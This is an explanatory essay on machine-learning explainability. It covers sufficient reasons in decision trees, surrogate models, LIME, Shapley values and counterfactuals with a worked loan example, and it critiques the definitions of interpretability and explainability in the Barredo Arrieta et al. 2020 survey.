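Suppose another lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone who both owns a home and has a steady job. If x1 stands for owning a home, x2 for having a guarantor and x3 for having a steady job, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is "x2 or (x1 and x3)". A tree for this rule might test x1 first, then x2, and test x3 only if x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.

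Ben has a guarantor and does not own a home. His path through the tree is "x1 = 0 and x2 = 1", which leads to "approve". Read as an explanation, this path means that the lender approved Ben because he does not own a home and has a guarantor. The first reason is misleading, because a guarantor is enough for approval and Ben would also have got the loan if he had owned a home.

The useful part of the path is a *sufficient reason*: a set of facts about a case that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and that would no longer do so if any fact were removed. Formally, let f be the model and v the inputs of the case. A set S of inputs is a sufficient reason for f(v) if every case with the same values as v on S also gets the output f(v), and no smaller set within S has this property. The only sufficient reason for Ben's output is x2 = 1. Izza and colleagues call this an "abductive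 explanation" and regard it as one answer to the question "Why?"

A case can have several sufficient reasons. Carla owns a home, has a guarantor and has a steady job. The guarantor alone is enough for her approval, and so are the home and the job together. Her path through the tree tests only for the home and the guarantor, so it contains one complete reason (the guarantor) and half of the other (the home).

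Izza and colleagues also define an answer to "Why not?" as a smallest set of inputs that could change the output if they were free to vary. The lender would refuse Carla only if she lost her guarantor and either her home or her job. Each sufficient reason contains at least one input from every such set.

Asking the questions in a different order does not solve the problem. If the tree begins with x2, Ben's path is just "x2 = 1", but an applicant with a home, a job and no guarantor gets the path "x2 = 0, x1 = 1 and x3 = 1", in which "x2 = 0" is unnecessary. If the tree begins with x3, the path for a jobless applicant with a guarantor includes "x3 = 0", which is also unnecessary. Every tree for this rule has at least one path with an unnecessary condition. Izza and colleagues prove that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without such conditions, and they argue that these functions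 are very unlikely to occur in practice.

They found surplus conditions in almost every real tree they examined, which supports this. One textbook tree predicts whether a person will read or skip a post in a discussion thread. It predicts "reads" for a short follow-up post by a known author after testing all three facts. But it makes the same prediction when such a post starts a new thread, so the post's length and author are enough. A published tree for recidivism data also checks whether a 25-year-old with two prior offences committed juvenile crimes, although age and prior offences already determine the prediction. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had measured this redundancy in trees that two learning programs built from many data sets, including ones on mushrooms and recidivism.

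Izza and colleagues warn that surplus conditions could do harm in medicine by distracting a doctor from the symptoms that matter for the diagnosis. To remove them, a program drops each condition on a path in turn and checks whether the rest still guarantee the output. The rest do if every path to a different output contradicts at least one of them. In the tree that begins with x1, dropping "no home" from Ben's path leaves "guarantor", and every path to "refuse" includes having no guarantor, so the home condition can go.

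Rule lists have a similar surplus. If rule 3,112 of model B refuses Ana a loan, the earlier rules that also end in "refuse" could not have got her the loan, so a sufficient reason has to exclude only the earlier rules that end in "approve". A single fact about Ana may exclude hundreds of them.

A person can find a sufficient reason by eye in a decision tree with three questions, but needs a program to find one in a larger tree. So even a decision tree, a standard example of an interpretable model, may depend on an added tool for a short explanation.

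### Rules taken from a neural network

Rules are so well regarded that researchers also try to extract them from models that contain none. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite work from 1995 onwards that converts opaque models into rules or trees. This process, called rule extraction, produces a surrogate model, which is a simpler model that imitates the outputs of another. One method is to feed a network many inputs, record its outputs, and fit rules to those outputs instead of to real outcomes.

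The 11-parameter network is small enough to try this by hand. Take 27 invented applications that combine debts of 20, 40 or 60 percent of income, zero, one or two missed payments, and one, three or five years in the job. The network approves 15 of them and refuses 12. The following list imitates it fairly well:

1. If the applicant has missed two or more payments, refuse.
2. Else if debts exceed 50 percent of income and the applicant has held the job for less than four years, refuse.

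Else approve.

The list agrees with the network on 24 of the 27 applications, so its fidelity is 89 percent. It is as readable as model A, and anyone who saw it alone would think it simulatable and decomposable. It also seems to meet Michie's strong criterion, since it puts what the network learned into symbolic form.

But the network adds up weighted inputs and contains neither of these rules. It has no threshold at 50 percent and doesn't treat a second missed payment specially, and a long time in the job can make up for missed payments. In one of the three disagreements, the network approves an applicant whom the list refuses, with two missed payments, debts of 20 percent and five years in the job. More rules could remove all three disagreements, but the list would still only describe the network's outputs on 27 applications. Rudin's case against using such descriptions in high-stakes decisions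 starts from this difference between a model's outputs and how it computes them.

With model A, the lender's computer applies the same rules that Ana reads, so the rules always match its decisions. An extracted list can disagree with the network it came from. For example, Ana has one missed payment and debts of 45 percent. Neither rule in the list applies to her, so the list approves her, but the network refuses her.

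## Explainability as giving an account

A lender could give Ana the two-rule list as an account of how the 11-parameter network usually behaves, even though the list does not describe what the network computes. A model is explainable if someone or something can produce an account of it that the audience can understand, whether or not anyone can follow the model itself.

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) defines a system as explainable to a group of people, with regard to some aspect of the system, if there is a means of producing an explanation of that aspect for that group. The means can be the system itself, another system or a human expert. The group must have access to this means, since an explanation they can't get doesn't help them. By this definition, model D, the secret three-rule list, is explainable to its owner's staff but not to Ana, unless the owner lets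 someone tell her which rule applied.

The thing that explains can therefore be separate from the thing it explains, as the attribution tool is from the network in model C. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives the example of a phone app that explains what a smart coffee machine is doing. A system that produces accounts of itself is a special case, which the paper calls self-explainable. The paper also proposes making correctness part of the definition.

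### The act, the statement and the understanding

In everyday English, "explanation" can mean the act of explaining or the words used to explain. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, use "explanation" only for the process of describing facts so that a person understands them better, and call the resulting statement the *explanans*. The person then has to interpret the statement, or give it a meaning. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) also divides the act of explaining into two parts. The explainer works out the causes of an event and selects some of them, then passes this knowledge on to another person.

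In Ana's case, the tool does the explaining by running altered applications through the network. The statement is a set of numbers, such as minus 28 for her debts and minus 12 for the missed payment. The understanding is what Ana now grasps about her refusal. Any of these can fail without the others failing. For example, the tool might calculate minus 28 correctly and the clerk might report it accurately, but Ana might still think she has to cut her debts by 28 percent. Palacio and colleagues therefore want the two sides to agree in advance on how to read the symbols, for instance which colours on a heat map stand for high values.

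Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must produce understanding. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as insights that lead to understanding, and suggest checking this by questioning people afterwards, much as teachers test pupils. Leue and colleagues require only a contribution to understanding. On Sokol and Flach's stricter view, the same printout could explain model C to a statistician but not to Ana, so nobody could call a system explainable without testing it on its audience. Besold and Uckelman similarly accept that no single answer from a system is guaranteed to be an explanation for everyone.

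### An interface that is accurate and comprehensible

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision maker that must be both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. A printout of all model C's parameters would be accurate, but Ana could not use it. A letter stating that she "did not meet our lending criteria" would be easy to read, but it would fit every refusal equally well, so it would not be an accurate proxy for the network. Rule 2 of model A meets both conditions.

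Guidotti and colleagues measure a proxy's accuracy by its fidelity, which they calculate like ordinary accuracy but with the black box's outputs in place of real outcomes. If the network refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, a proxy with high fidelity refuses that person too. Comprehensibility is harder to measure. Some of the papers they reviewed approximated an explanation's complexity, for example by the size of the model, but none tested experimentally how long people needed to understand an explanation.

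Guidotti and colleagues distinguish explanations by what the interface covers. The two-rule list is a model explanation because it is a proxy for the whole network. Ana's attribution scores are an outcome explanation because they concern one output. A graph of how the network's outputs change with debts would be an inspection of the black box. Guidotti and colleagues also include the design of transparent models such as model A, where the model serves as its own interface.

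### Interpretability and completeness

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) judge explanations by two standards that resemble Guidotti's. An explanation is interpretable if it describes a system's internals in a way people can understand. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and it is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

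The owner of a neural network can always explain it completely by publishing every parameter and operation, but such an explanation can be too long for a person to check. Gilpin and colleagues note that ResNet, a well-known image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one image. At ten seconds per operation, a person would need more than 3,000 years to check one classification. A simple explanation such as "the network dislikes debt" is easy to understand, but a person who relied on it would predict the network's decisions poorly. Gilpin and colleagues think it is difficult for an explanation to be both complete and easy to understand, and they want systems to offer a range of explanations, from simple to detailed.

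They call explainable models "interpretable by default" but add that the reverse is not always true. This follows from their definitions, since explainability requires both an understandable description and enough completeness for the system to answer relevant questions and for others to audit it. A model with only a simple, inaccurate description is interpretable in their sense but not explainable. Interpretability in this sense depends on the description, so even model C can have it if someone writes a readable summary of its internals.

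The same paper warns that people prefer simple descriptions, so developers who rely on users' ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to build trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand.

Their test for when an explanation is finished is less convincing. They hold that a "why" question is answered when one can no longer keep asking why. But as MYCIN's tetracycline rule showed, people usually stop asking because they know enough for their purpose, even though they could ask more.

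### Four kinds of system

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, classify systems by what they offer the user:

- Opaque: the user cannot see how the system turns inputs into outputs, because of secrecy or because inspecting the system gives no insight.
- Interpretable: the user can see, study and understand the mathematical steps from input to output.
- Comprehensible: the system produces symbols along with its output, such as words or images, which help the user relate the output to the input.
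- Truly explainable: the system also reasons from such symbols to an explanation of its own.

Besold and Uckelman call a system that is both comprehensible and opaque a "communicating black box". Model C is an example, because its tool lists debts and a missed payment as factors that lowered Ana's chances, but Ana has to work out why a lender would care about them.

Doran and colleagues compare this with a doctor. A patient cannot follow how the doctor gets from symptoms and test results to a diagnosis, but the doctor is comprehensible to the patient because she points to a few high-level signs in the results. She can also take other doctors through the technical steps from the results to the diagnosis and let them check each one, so to them she is interpretable. The explanation she gives the patient may leave out worrying details that don't affect the treatment, so Doran and colleagues doubt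 that completeness is always desirable. Gilpin and colleagues would at least want the fuller explanation to be available.

They mainly object that interpretable and comprehensible systems enable explanations without producing them. Two analysts with different background knowledge could draw different explanations from the same symbols. Doran and colleagues therefore propose adding a reasoning engine and a store of knowledge about the field. MYCIN had no such store behind its rules. For Ana, the reasoning engine might combine "high debts" with a stored fact, "large repayments leave less money for a new loan", and deduce why her debts count against her.

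The proposal's engine reasons about the network's symbols, not its calculations, so it could produce a sensible argument for a refusal the network reached in some other way.

### Fitting a small model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to build a local surrogate for any model from that model's inputs and outputs alone. The 11-parameter network can therefore stand in for model C, and a reader can check its numbers. Its score for Ana is −0.1, which means a refusal.

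A LIME-style tool first alters her application. Suppose it tries debts of 35, 45 and 55 percent of income, zero, one and two missed payments, and two, three and four years in the job, which makes 27 combinations including her own. It runs each one through the network. Without the missed payment, for example, Ana's score would be 2.9, and with a fourth year in the job it would be 1.1. The tool then gives more weight to applications that resemble hers. Here her own counts fully, and the weight halves for each input that differs. Finally, it finds the linear model with the smallest weighted squared error:

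score ≈ 0.30 − 0.66 × (extra debt, in steps of 10 percentage points) − 2.18 × (extra missed payments) + 0.81 × (extra years in job)

"Extra" means compared with Ana. The formula suggests that a missed payment affects the network's decision much more than ten points of debt, and it agrees with the network on 25 of the 27 applications. One of the two exceptions is Ana's own application. She has nothing extra, so the surrogate gives her 0.30 and approves her.

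The error arises because the network's output is not linear near her case. Her one missed payment lowers her score by 3.0 points, but a second would lower it by only another 1.5, and the linear surrogate has to approximate both effects with a single weight. If the tool made only tiny changes to her application, the weights would be −0.8, −3 and +1.2, and the surrogate would give her exactly −0.1. It would then score someone with a second missed payment far too low. The weights therefore depend on how large a neighbourhood the tool's user chooses.

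LIME's general formula is to choose the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, π gives nearby cases more weight, L is the weighted error and Ω penalises complexity, for example by limiting the number of inputs. CORELS makes a similar trade-off between error and length, but it fits real outcomes, while LIME fits another model's outputs. LIME also draws its altered cases at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made the method fairly robust to this, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

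LIME deletes words from text and greys out patches of images, since people can understand these changes even if the model uses quite different features internally. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation exposed a serious fault without anyone following the classifier's calculations.

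### Dividing a score among the inputs

Shapley values are calculated by changing a reference applicant's inputs to Ana's one at a time. Suppose the reference applicant has debts of 35 percent, no missed payments and four years in the job, and the network's score is 4.2. Changing the debts to Ana's lowers the score to 4.0, adding her missed payment lowers it to 1.1, and reducing the time in the job to three years lowers it to −0.1. In this order, her debts lower the score by 0.2 points. If the missed payment came first, they would lower it by 0.8. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over all possible orders (six for three inputs).

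A different reference gives different values, as the right-hand column shows for an applicant with two years in the job instead of four:

| Input | Compared with four years in job | Compared with two years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Missed payment | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| Years in job | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Total difference in score | −4.3 | −2.3 |

The two columns are correct answers to different questions, so Ana's three years in the job count against her in one comparison and for her in the other.

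In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and several other methods explain an output as a sum of contributions. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The contributions must add up to the model's actual output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first condition, which is why the surrogate could give Ana 0.30 instead of −0.1.

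The theorem determines how to divide the total but not which applicant to compare Ana with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on choices like this and that researchers should report them. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

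### The smallest change that would reverse the outcome

Ana may care less about how much each input contributed to her score than about what would get her the loan. A counterfactual explanation identifies changes to those inputs that would have produced a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

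Ana's score reaches zero if her debts fall from 45 to 43.75 percent of her income, so paying off just over $500 would get her the loan. So would just over one more month in her job. A program can find such changes by searching for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − target score)² + distance(x, x′)

where x is the original application. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies in the data, and then adding up the results. If debts typically vary by 10 percentage points and time in the job by two years, the debt change has a distance of 0.125 and the job change about 0.04, so the program advises Ana to wait. If time in the job typically varied by only half a year, its distance would be about 0.17 and the program would advise her to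 pay off debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because the closest one may be of no use to them.

The search can also return impossible cases, such as one in which Ana has missed 0.96 payments. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a small network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the predictions don't depend on race, because it reveals only some of the facts a decision depends on.

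### People as black boxes

Every method above treats the model as a black box, and people routinely treat each other the same way. Lipton notes that humans have none of the three forms of transparency, yet they regularly explain their decisions. If people accept a loan officer's reasons, it seems unfair to demand more of a network.

But the reasons people give for their decisions can be misleading. Lipton points to hiring and college admissions, where reasons such as "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A model's explanations can mislead too. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the actions in a task and a second, trained on human players' explanations, explained them. The second model's explanations could sound plausible without describing what the first model did. Besold and Uckelman remark that people are good at rationalising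 their decisions afterwards, but that we don't generally accept these rationalisations as adequate explanations.

A listener can't tell from the wording of the loan officer's reason whether it is honest or a rationalisation, so the listener has to compare cases. If the officer says Ana was rejected for her debts but has approved similar applicants who owed more, the reason is doubtful. A network is easier to test this way, because the same application can be run through it a thousand times with small changes, and earlier runs don't affect later ones.

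### Whether explainability needs interpretability

Wachter and colleagues think explanations do not require people to understand how a system works, though they consider that understanding important. Ana can act on the advice to pay off $500 without knowing that the network has units or weights. Many practitioners use the two terms similarly. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took explainability to concern a model's output, regardless of how the model works inside, and 10 took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also distinguishes making decisions understandable to users from finding out how a model actually works.

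For Sokol and Flach, explainability is reasoning applied to transparent insights about a system, in light of what the listener already knows. The insights have to be transparent even if the system is a black box. Lundberg and Lee build a similar requirement into their definition of an explanation as an *interpretable* approximation of the original model. A surrogate with 10,000 weights would not help Ana any more than the network does.

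These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different things. The account has to be understandable, even if the model behind it is not. An interpretable model is not always enough, either. Sokol and Flach observe that a very deep decision tree is transparent but no longer explains much, because people can't reason about its structure. A program can help by finding a counterfactual, a similar case with a different outcome.

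An opaque model makes accounts harder to check. Ana can test the advice about her debts if the lender reruns her application with debts of $17,400, which the network would approve. The −2.7 for her missed payment is an average over six orders of changing the inputs, and it depends on a reference applicant chosen by the lender. To check it, she would need to know which applicant the lender chose and have several more applications run. Even then, she would not know whether the figure was faithful to the network's computation.

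## The definitions of Arrieta et al. (2020)

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues proposed a definition of explainability that many later papers repeat. It is unclear whether model C, in which a neural network makes the decision and a separate tool explains it, meets this definition. As worded, the definition requires the details or reasons to come from the AI itself, but much of the survey is about tools like the one in model C.

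The survey's twelve authors worked at universities, research centres and companies in Spain and France. They reviewed about 400 works, partly to give newcomers a reference, and arranged them in two taxonomies. One covers machine learning models of all kinds and separates those that people can understand unaided from those that need post hoc explanation. The other covers only explanation methods for deep learning and uses categories specific to it, such as explaining a network layer by layer.

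Arrieta et al. also wanted to settle the vocabulary. They thought "the interchangeable misuse of interpretability and explainability" helped keep researchers from finding common ground.

### A passive and an active characteristic

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, "the level at which a given model makes sense for a human observer". They define explainability as an active characteristic that covers "any action or procedure taken by a model" to clarify or detail its internal functions.

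Model A, the published three-rule list, is interpretable in this sense even when nobody is using it, because anyone who opens the file can follow the rules. MYCIN, the medical expert system, was interpretable and also active, since it printed the relevant rule when a doctor typed WHY. A large network trained to print a paragraph about its own workings would be active without being interpretable, because it would be taking an action to clarify those workings but nobody could follow its weights.

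Interpretability is "passive" in this definition, but it still depends on both the model and the observer the definition mentions. The same rule list may be more interpretable to a loan officer than to an applicant who isn't sure what counts as a missed payment.

### Five related terms

The survey then gives a short glossary, which the authors introduce as a summary of the most common usage:

- Understandability, or intelligibility, means that a person understands how a model works without needing an explanation of its internal structure or its algorithm. Ana has some understanding of this kind if she knows that the lender's model counts debts and missed payments against applicants.
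- Comprehensibility is the ability of a learning algorithm to represent what it has learned in a form that people understand. The idea comes from Michalski's comprehensibility postulate, which also asks that each part of a description be a single "chunk" of information that reads directly as natural language. Since this is hard to quantify, researchers usually measure the model's complexity instead.
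- Interpretability is an "ability to explain or to provide the meaning" of something in words that a person can understand. The entry closely follows a definition by the researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim.
- Explainability goes with Guidotti and colleagues' idea of an explanation as an accurate and comprehensible interface between people and a decision maker.
- Transparency means that a model is understandable by itself. It has three levels, which are Lipton's simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

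Comprehensibility is a property of a learning algorithm, and transparency is a property of a model. CORELS, a learning algorithm that searches for short rule lists, can be comprehensible, and the list it finds can be transparent. An interface is neither a learning algorithm nor a model.

Arrieta et al. consider understandability the most essential of the five terms. They call it two-sided because it depends on both the model and the person, so they put the audience at the centre of their own definition. But they use "understandability" in two senses. In the glossary it concerns how a model works, and a paragraph later it measures how well a person can understand a decision. With model B, Ana could understand the decision from rule 3,112 without knowing much about how the other 4,999 rules work.

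### From a dictionary entry to a definition

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues begin with DARPA's description of XAI as a suite of techniques that would enable people "to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. They find this description incomplete because researchers also want explainable models for other purposes, such as finding causes or checking fairness. They then reject defining an explainable AI as one that "produces explanations about its functioning", because this leaves out what the explanations are for.

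Arrieta et al. then turn to the Cambridge Dictionary, which defined an explanation as the details or reasons that someone gives "to make something clear or ...". They replace "someone" with a model and "something" with the model's functioning. They also add an audience, because the listener affects both which details or reasons to give and whether these make anything clear. In the final version, an AI is explainable to a given audience if it "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

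The survey's discussion of logistic regression shows why the audience matters. Arrieta et al. consider this kind of model transparent, but think that people without training in statistics may still need graphs or other post hoc help to understand it. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10 percent of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46 percent when they saw natural frequencies. For Ana, the same model's output could be written as "a 38 percent chance of repayment" or as "38 out of 100 applicants like you repay". Even so, a summary table marks post hoc analysis as "not needed" for linear and logistic regression. Arrieta et al. probably assume an expert reader here, since the table has one row for each type of model and no column for the audience.

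The final definition includes no purpose beyond clarity, although Arrieta et al. rejected the shorter version for leaving purpose out. They say their definition implicitly assumes further purposes, such as greater trust in the model's output, but they could have defended the shorter version with the same assumption.

The definition also does not require reasons, because details are enough. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children describes what the program does without giving the medical reason, but it could still make the program's functioning clear to a doctor. The definition mentions reasons partly by chance. When Palacio and colleagues consulted the same dictionary in January 2021, the entry read "the details or other information", so a definition based on it would not have mentioned reasons.

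A more serious gap is that the final definition omits accuracy, which Arrieta et al. require of the interface in their glossary entry on explainability. The definition could be read as ruling out false accounts, since these only seem to make a model's functioning clear, but the audience may be unable to tell the difference. For example, the two-rule list extracted from the 11-parameter network is very clear, yet it would lead Ana to expect an approval when the network refuses her. Arrieta et al. later discuss this problem as an "approximation dilemma", in which an explanation has to be simple enough for its audience without leaving out the model's essential features. So they do care about accuracy, but someone who quotes only the definition will miss that.

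Arrieta et al. also suggest a way to measure explainability. They argue that it is hard to measure objectively whether a person has understood something, but that it might be easier to measure how far one can explain a model's internals. They count any means of simplifying a model or its outputs as an XAI approach, and hold that the size of the simplification corresponds to how explainable the result is. This measure again leaves out the audience. If someone cut model B from 5,000 rules to 50, it would show a hundredfold improvement for every reader, even one who finds 50 rules no easier than 5,000. Arrieta et al. may only have meant to give an example of something researchers can count, since they admit that the benefit of a graph or a written explanation is much harder to quantify.

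### Six kinds of explanation and nine goals

The survey divides post hoc methods into six kinds. Text explanations use words or symbols to describe a model's workings or results, while visualisations show its behaviour in pictures. Local explanations cover only part of the model's behaviour, such as how it treats applicants similar to Ana. Explanations by example pick out cases that represent what the model has learned. Explanations by simplification replace the model with a simpler imitation, like the two-rule list. Feature relevance methods score each input, as model C's tool does.

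The kinds of explanation overlap because some are defined by form and others by content or scope. LIME's surrogate is simple and local, so Arrieta et al. list it under both simplification and local explanation.

They also collected nine goals that researchers pursue through explainable models, and found that hardly any papers fully agreed on them. The last column of the table counts the papers the survey lists for each goal, and a paper can appear under several goals.

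| Goal | What it involves | Main audience | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | 9 |
| Causality | Finding relationships that may turn out to be causal | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Transferability | Knowing the model's limits well enough to reuse it elsewhere | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
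| Informativeness | Getting information from the model to support a decision | Everyone | 111 |
| Confidence | Checking that the model is stable and reliable | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | Finding bias in the data or the outputs | People affected by decisions, regulators | 14 |
| Accessibility | Helping non-experts take part in developing a model | Product owners, managers, people affected by decisions | 31 |
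| Interactivity | Letting users adjust the model and interact with it | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | 8 |
| Privacy awareness | Finding out what private information a model has stored or could reveal | People affected by decisions, regulators | 1 |

Trust is prominent in DARPA's description of XAI, but the survey lists only nine papers that have it as a goal. Most of the work it classifies is about getting information out of models. Ana would probably care more about fairness, which is a goal of 14 papers, and privacy, which is a goal of one.

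Arrieta et al. sometimes treat these goals as requirements. They write, for instance, that trustworthiness should "most certainly" be a property of any explainable model. Their definition doesn't imply this, and an explanation can be useful because it shows that a model does not deserve trust, as LIME's explanation of the classifier of religious posts did. If only trustworthy models could be explainable, no explanation could reveal that a model was untrustworthy. The nine goals make more sense as reasons for wanting an explanation.

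### Tensions between the definitions

The survey's definitions are not fully consistent. The glossary defines interpretability as an "ability to explain", which sounds like something a model does. Just before the glossary, however, the survey describes interpretability as a passive characteristic and associates actions with explainability. The conflict is milder if the glossary only records how other researchers use the words. "Provide the meaning" can also be passive, since a road sign provides meaning to drivers without doing anything, and Model A provides the meaning of its decisions in the same way. Still, it is odd that Arrieta et al. object to mixing up the two words but define one in terms of the other without comment.

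Arrieta et al. write that interpretability is "also expressed as transparency", but give transparency a separate glossary entry. They later write that transparent models "convey some degree of interpretability by themselves", which suggests how the two might differ. Interpretability would then be a matter of degree, and a model would be transparent if it had enough of it without any help. Model B would have some interpretability, and whether it was also transparent would depend on the threshold. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, similarly follow the survey in calling a model transparent if it is interpretable by itself. Sokol and Flach, by contrast, treat interpretability and transparency as one term when they restate the survey's definitions.

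A bigger difficulty is that the definition requires the model to do the explaining. But the survey says that a model that isn't transparent needs a separate method to explain its decisions, and it describes these post hoc methods as "external XAI techniques". Model C's network takes no action to clarify anything, since the tool computes the scores. The tool doesn't examine the network's "internal functions" either, though the survey says that such scores clarify a model's inner functioning and calls the method indirect.

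The definition works better if "AI" means the whole system, including the attribution tool. The final wording allows this reading because it refers to an "Artificial Intelligence", where an earlier version referred to a model. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, borrow the definition and add that a system may have an "explainer component" that produces the details and reasons. The bank's network and attribution tool would then form one explainable system. But whether the bank's system is explainable would depend on what counts as part of it. If Ana's lawyer ran the same tool on the network from outside the bank, the scores would be the same, but the bank's system would not have produced them.

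The wording may also express a goal. Arrieta et al. later repeat Doran and colleagues' requirement that a truly explainable model not leave users to generate the explanation. Few of the post hoc methods in the survey would meet that requirement, and model C's list of scores certainly would not.

Arrieta et al. also call explainability the broader concept but link it to post hoc methods, which turn a "non-interpretable" model into an explainable one. If post hoc methods were the only source of explainability, it would be an alternative to interpretability, and model A would not be explainable. The survey's first taxonomy suggests a better reading, in which explainability is the general aim and can be reached either by designing a transparent model or by explaining an opaque one afterwards. Model A would then be explainable because its published rules are the details that make its functioning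 clear. Arrieta et al. don't keep to this reading throughout, since they mention only post hoc methods as a way to achieve explainability when they return to their definition near the end of the survey.

Arrieta et al.'s account of interpretability has a similar problem. They say that interpretability comes from a model's design, but also that post hoc techniques "enhance" the interpretability of models that lack it by design. An attribution tool can't change the design of a trained network, but it can help a person make more sense of the network. Their original definition of interpretability, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, allows for this. The claim that interpretability comes from design therefore needs weakening, perhaps to say that it comes mostly from design.

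Other inconsistencies look like slips. The introduction refers to a forthcoming new definition of explainability, but about a page later calls it the new definition of interpretability. The survey also discusses a trade-off between interpretability and predictive performance, which a later chapter describes as a trade-off between simple and exhaustive information about how a system works. A bank faces the first trade-off when it chooses a model and the second when it writes to Ana. Such slips are understandable in a survey with twelve authors, but they show how hard it is to keep the two terms apart, even for people who are trying to.

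### How later authors used the survey

The survey has 9,856 citations in Scopus, according to the research portal of Tecnalia, the Spanish research centre where its first author worked. But papers that cite the survey do not always adopt its definitions. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which reviews more than 50 surveys, counts it among the most cited reference works in the field but takes its own basic definitions from other authors.

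Čyras and colleagues adopted the definition word for word but extended the audience to include machines. They expect one AI agent will sometimes ask another to justify what it intends to do. They also kept the contrast between passive and active characteristics.

*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) keeps interpretability as a passive property of the model but assigns the active part to the explanation method, which explains the model to the user. This describes model C much better than the original wording. The paper then uses interpretability for inherently understandable models and explainability for post hoc methods, so explainability is no longer the broader concept.

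Markus and colleagues treat interpretability as a property related to an explanation and say this is "in line with" the 2020 survey, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had called interpretability a characteristic of a model. For Markus and colleagues, an explanation is interpretable if it is unambiguous and compact. It has fidelity if it is correct and contains enough information to work out the model's output for any input. They consider an AI system explainable if its model is interpretable in itself or if the system includes an explanation with both properties. Model A clearly meets this definition. The two-rule list is interpretable, but it would not make the 11-parameter network explainable because it gives the wrong output for Ana.

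*Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) quotes the same sentence about interpretability and builds on it. It defines explainability as providing insights to an audience to meet a need, and interpretability as how well those insights make sense given what the audience knows. For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, model C's network would have low interpretability because so little of it makes sense to an observer, whereas under the newer definition, interpretability depends on how well Ana can make sense of the attribution scores.

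Some of the original authors also changed their usage. Del Ser, Díaz-Rodríguez and Herrera co-wrote *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): What we know and what is left to attain Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2023) with seven others. That survey quotes the 2020 definition and calls it "widely embraced", but its own glossary defines explainability as a process of revealing how a model makes decisions, and interpretability as understanding the model's intrinsic properties. Its introduction also links interpretability to developers, who want to see how a model gets its results, and explainability to end users, who want to know whether they can trust a decision. The 2020 survey treated developers and end users as different audiences for explainability.

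Palacio and colleagues are more critical of the field's vocabulary. They complain that many definitions of "explanation" are circular or rely on undefined words like "interpretation" and "understanding", which leaves researchers with no agreed way to judge whether a model is explainable. They cite the 2020 survey only as evidence of the growth in research, but their complaint fits its glossary, in which nearly every entry depends on what people can understand and none defines understanding. Their own definition of an explanation also refers to understanding, though they add an account of how understanding comes about.

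Sokol and Flach have a more practical objection. They accept that definitions like these are more or less precise and can label techniques, but doubt that the definitions help people navigate the field.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) repeats a 2021 criticism that earlier definitions treated explanation as independent of its context. This is not quite fair to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who included the audience in their definition. However, the 2025 definition also requires an explanation to be accurate to the model and to fulfil its purpose, while the 2020 definition mentions neither accuracy nor any purpose beyond clarity.

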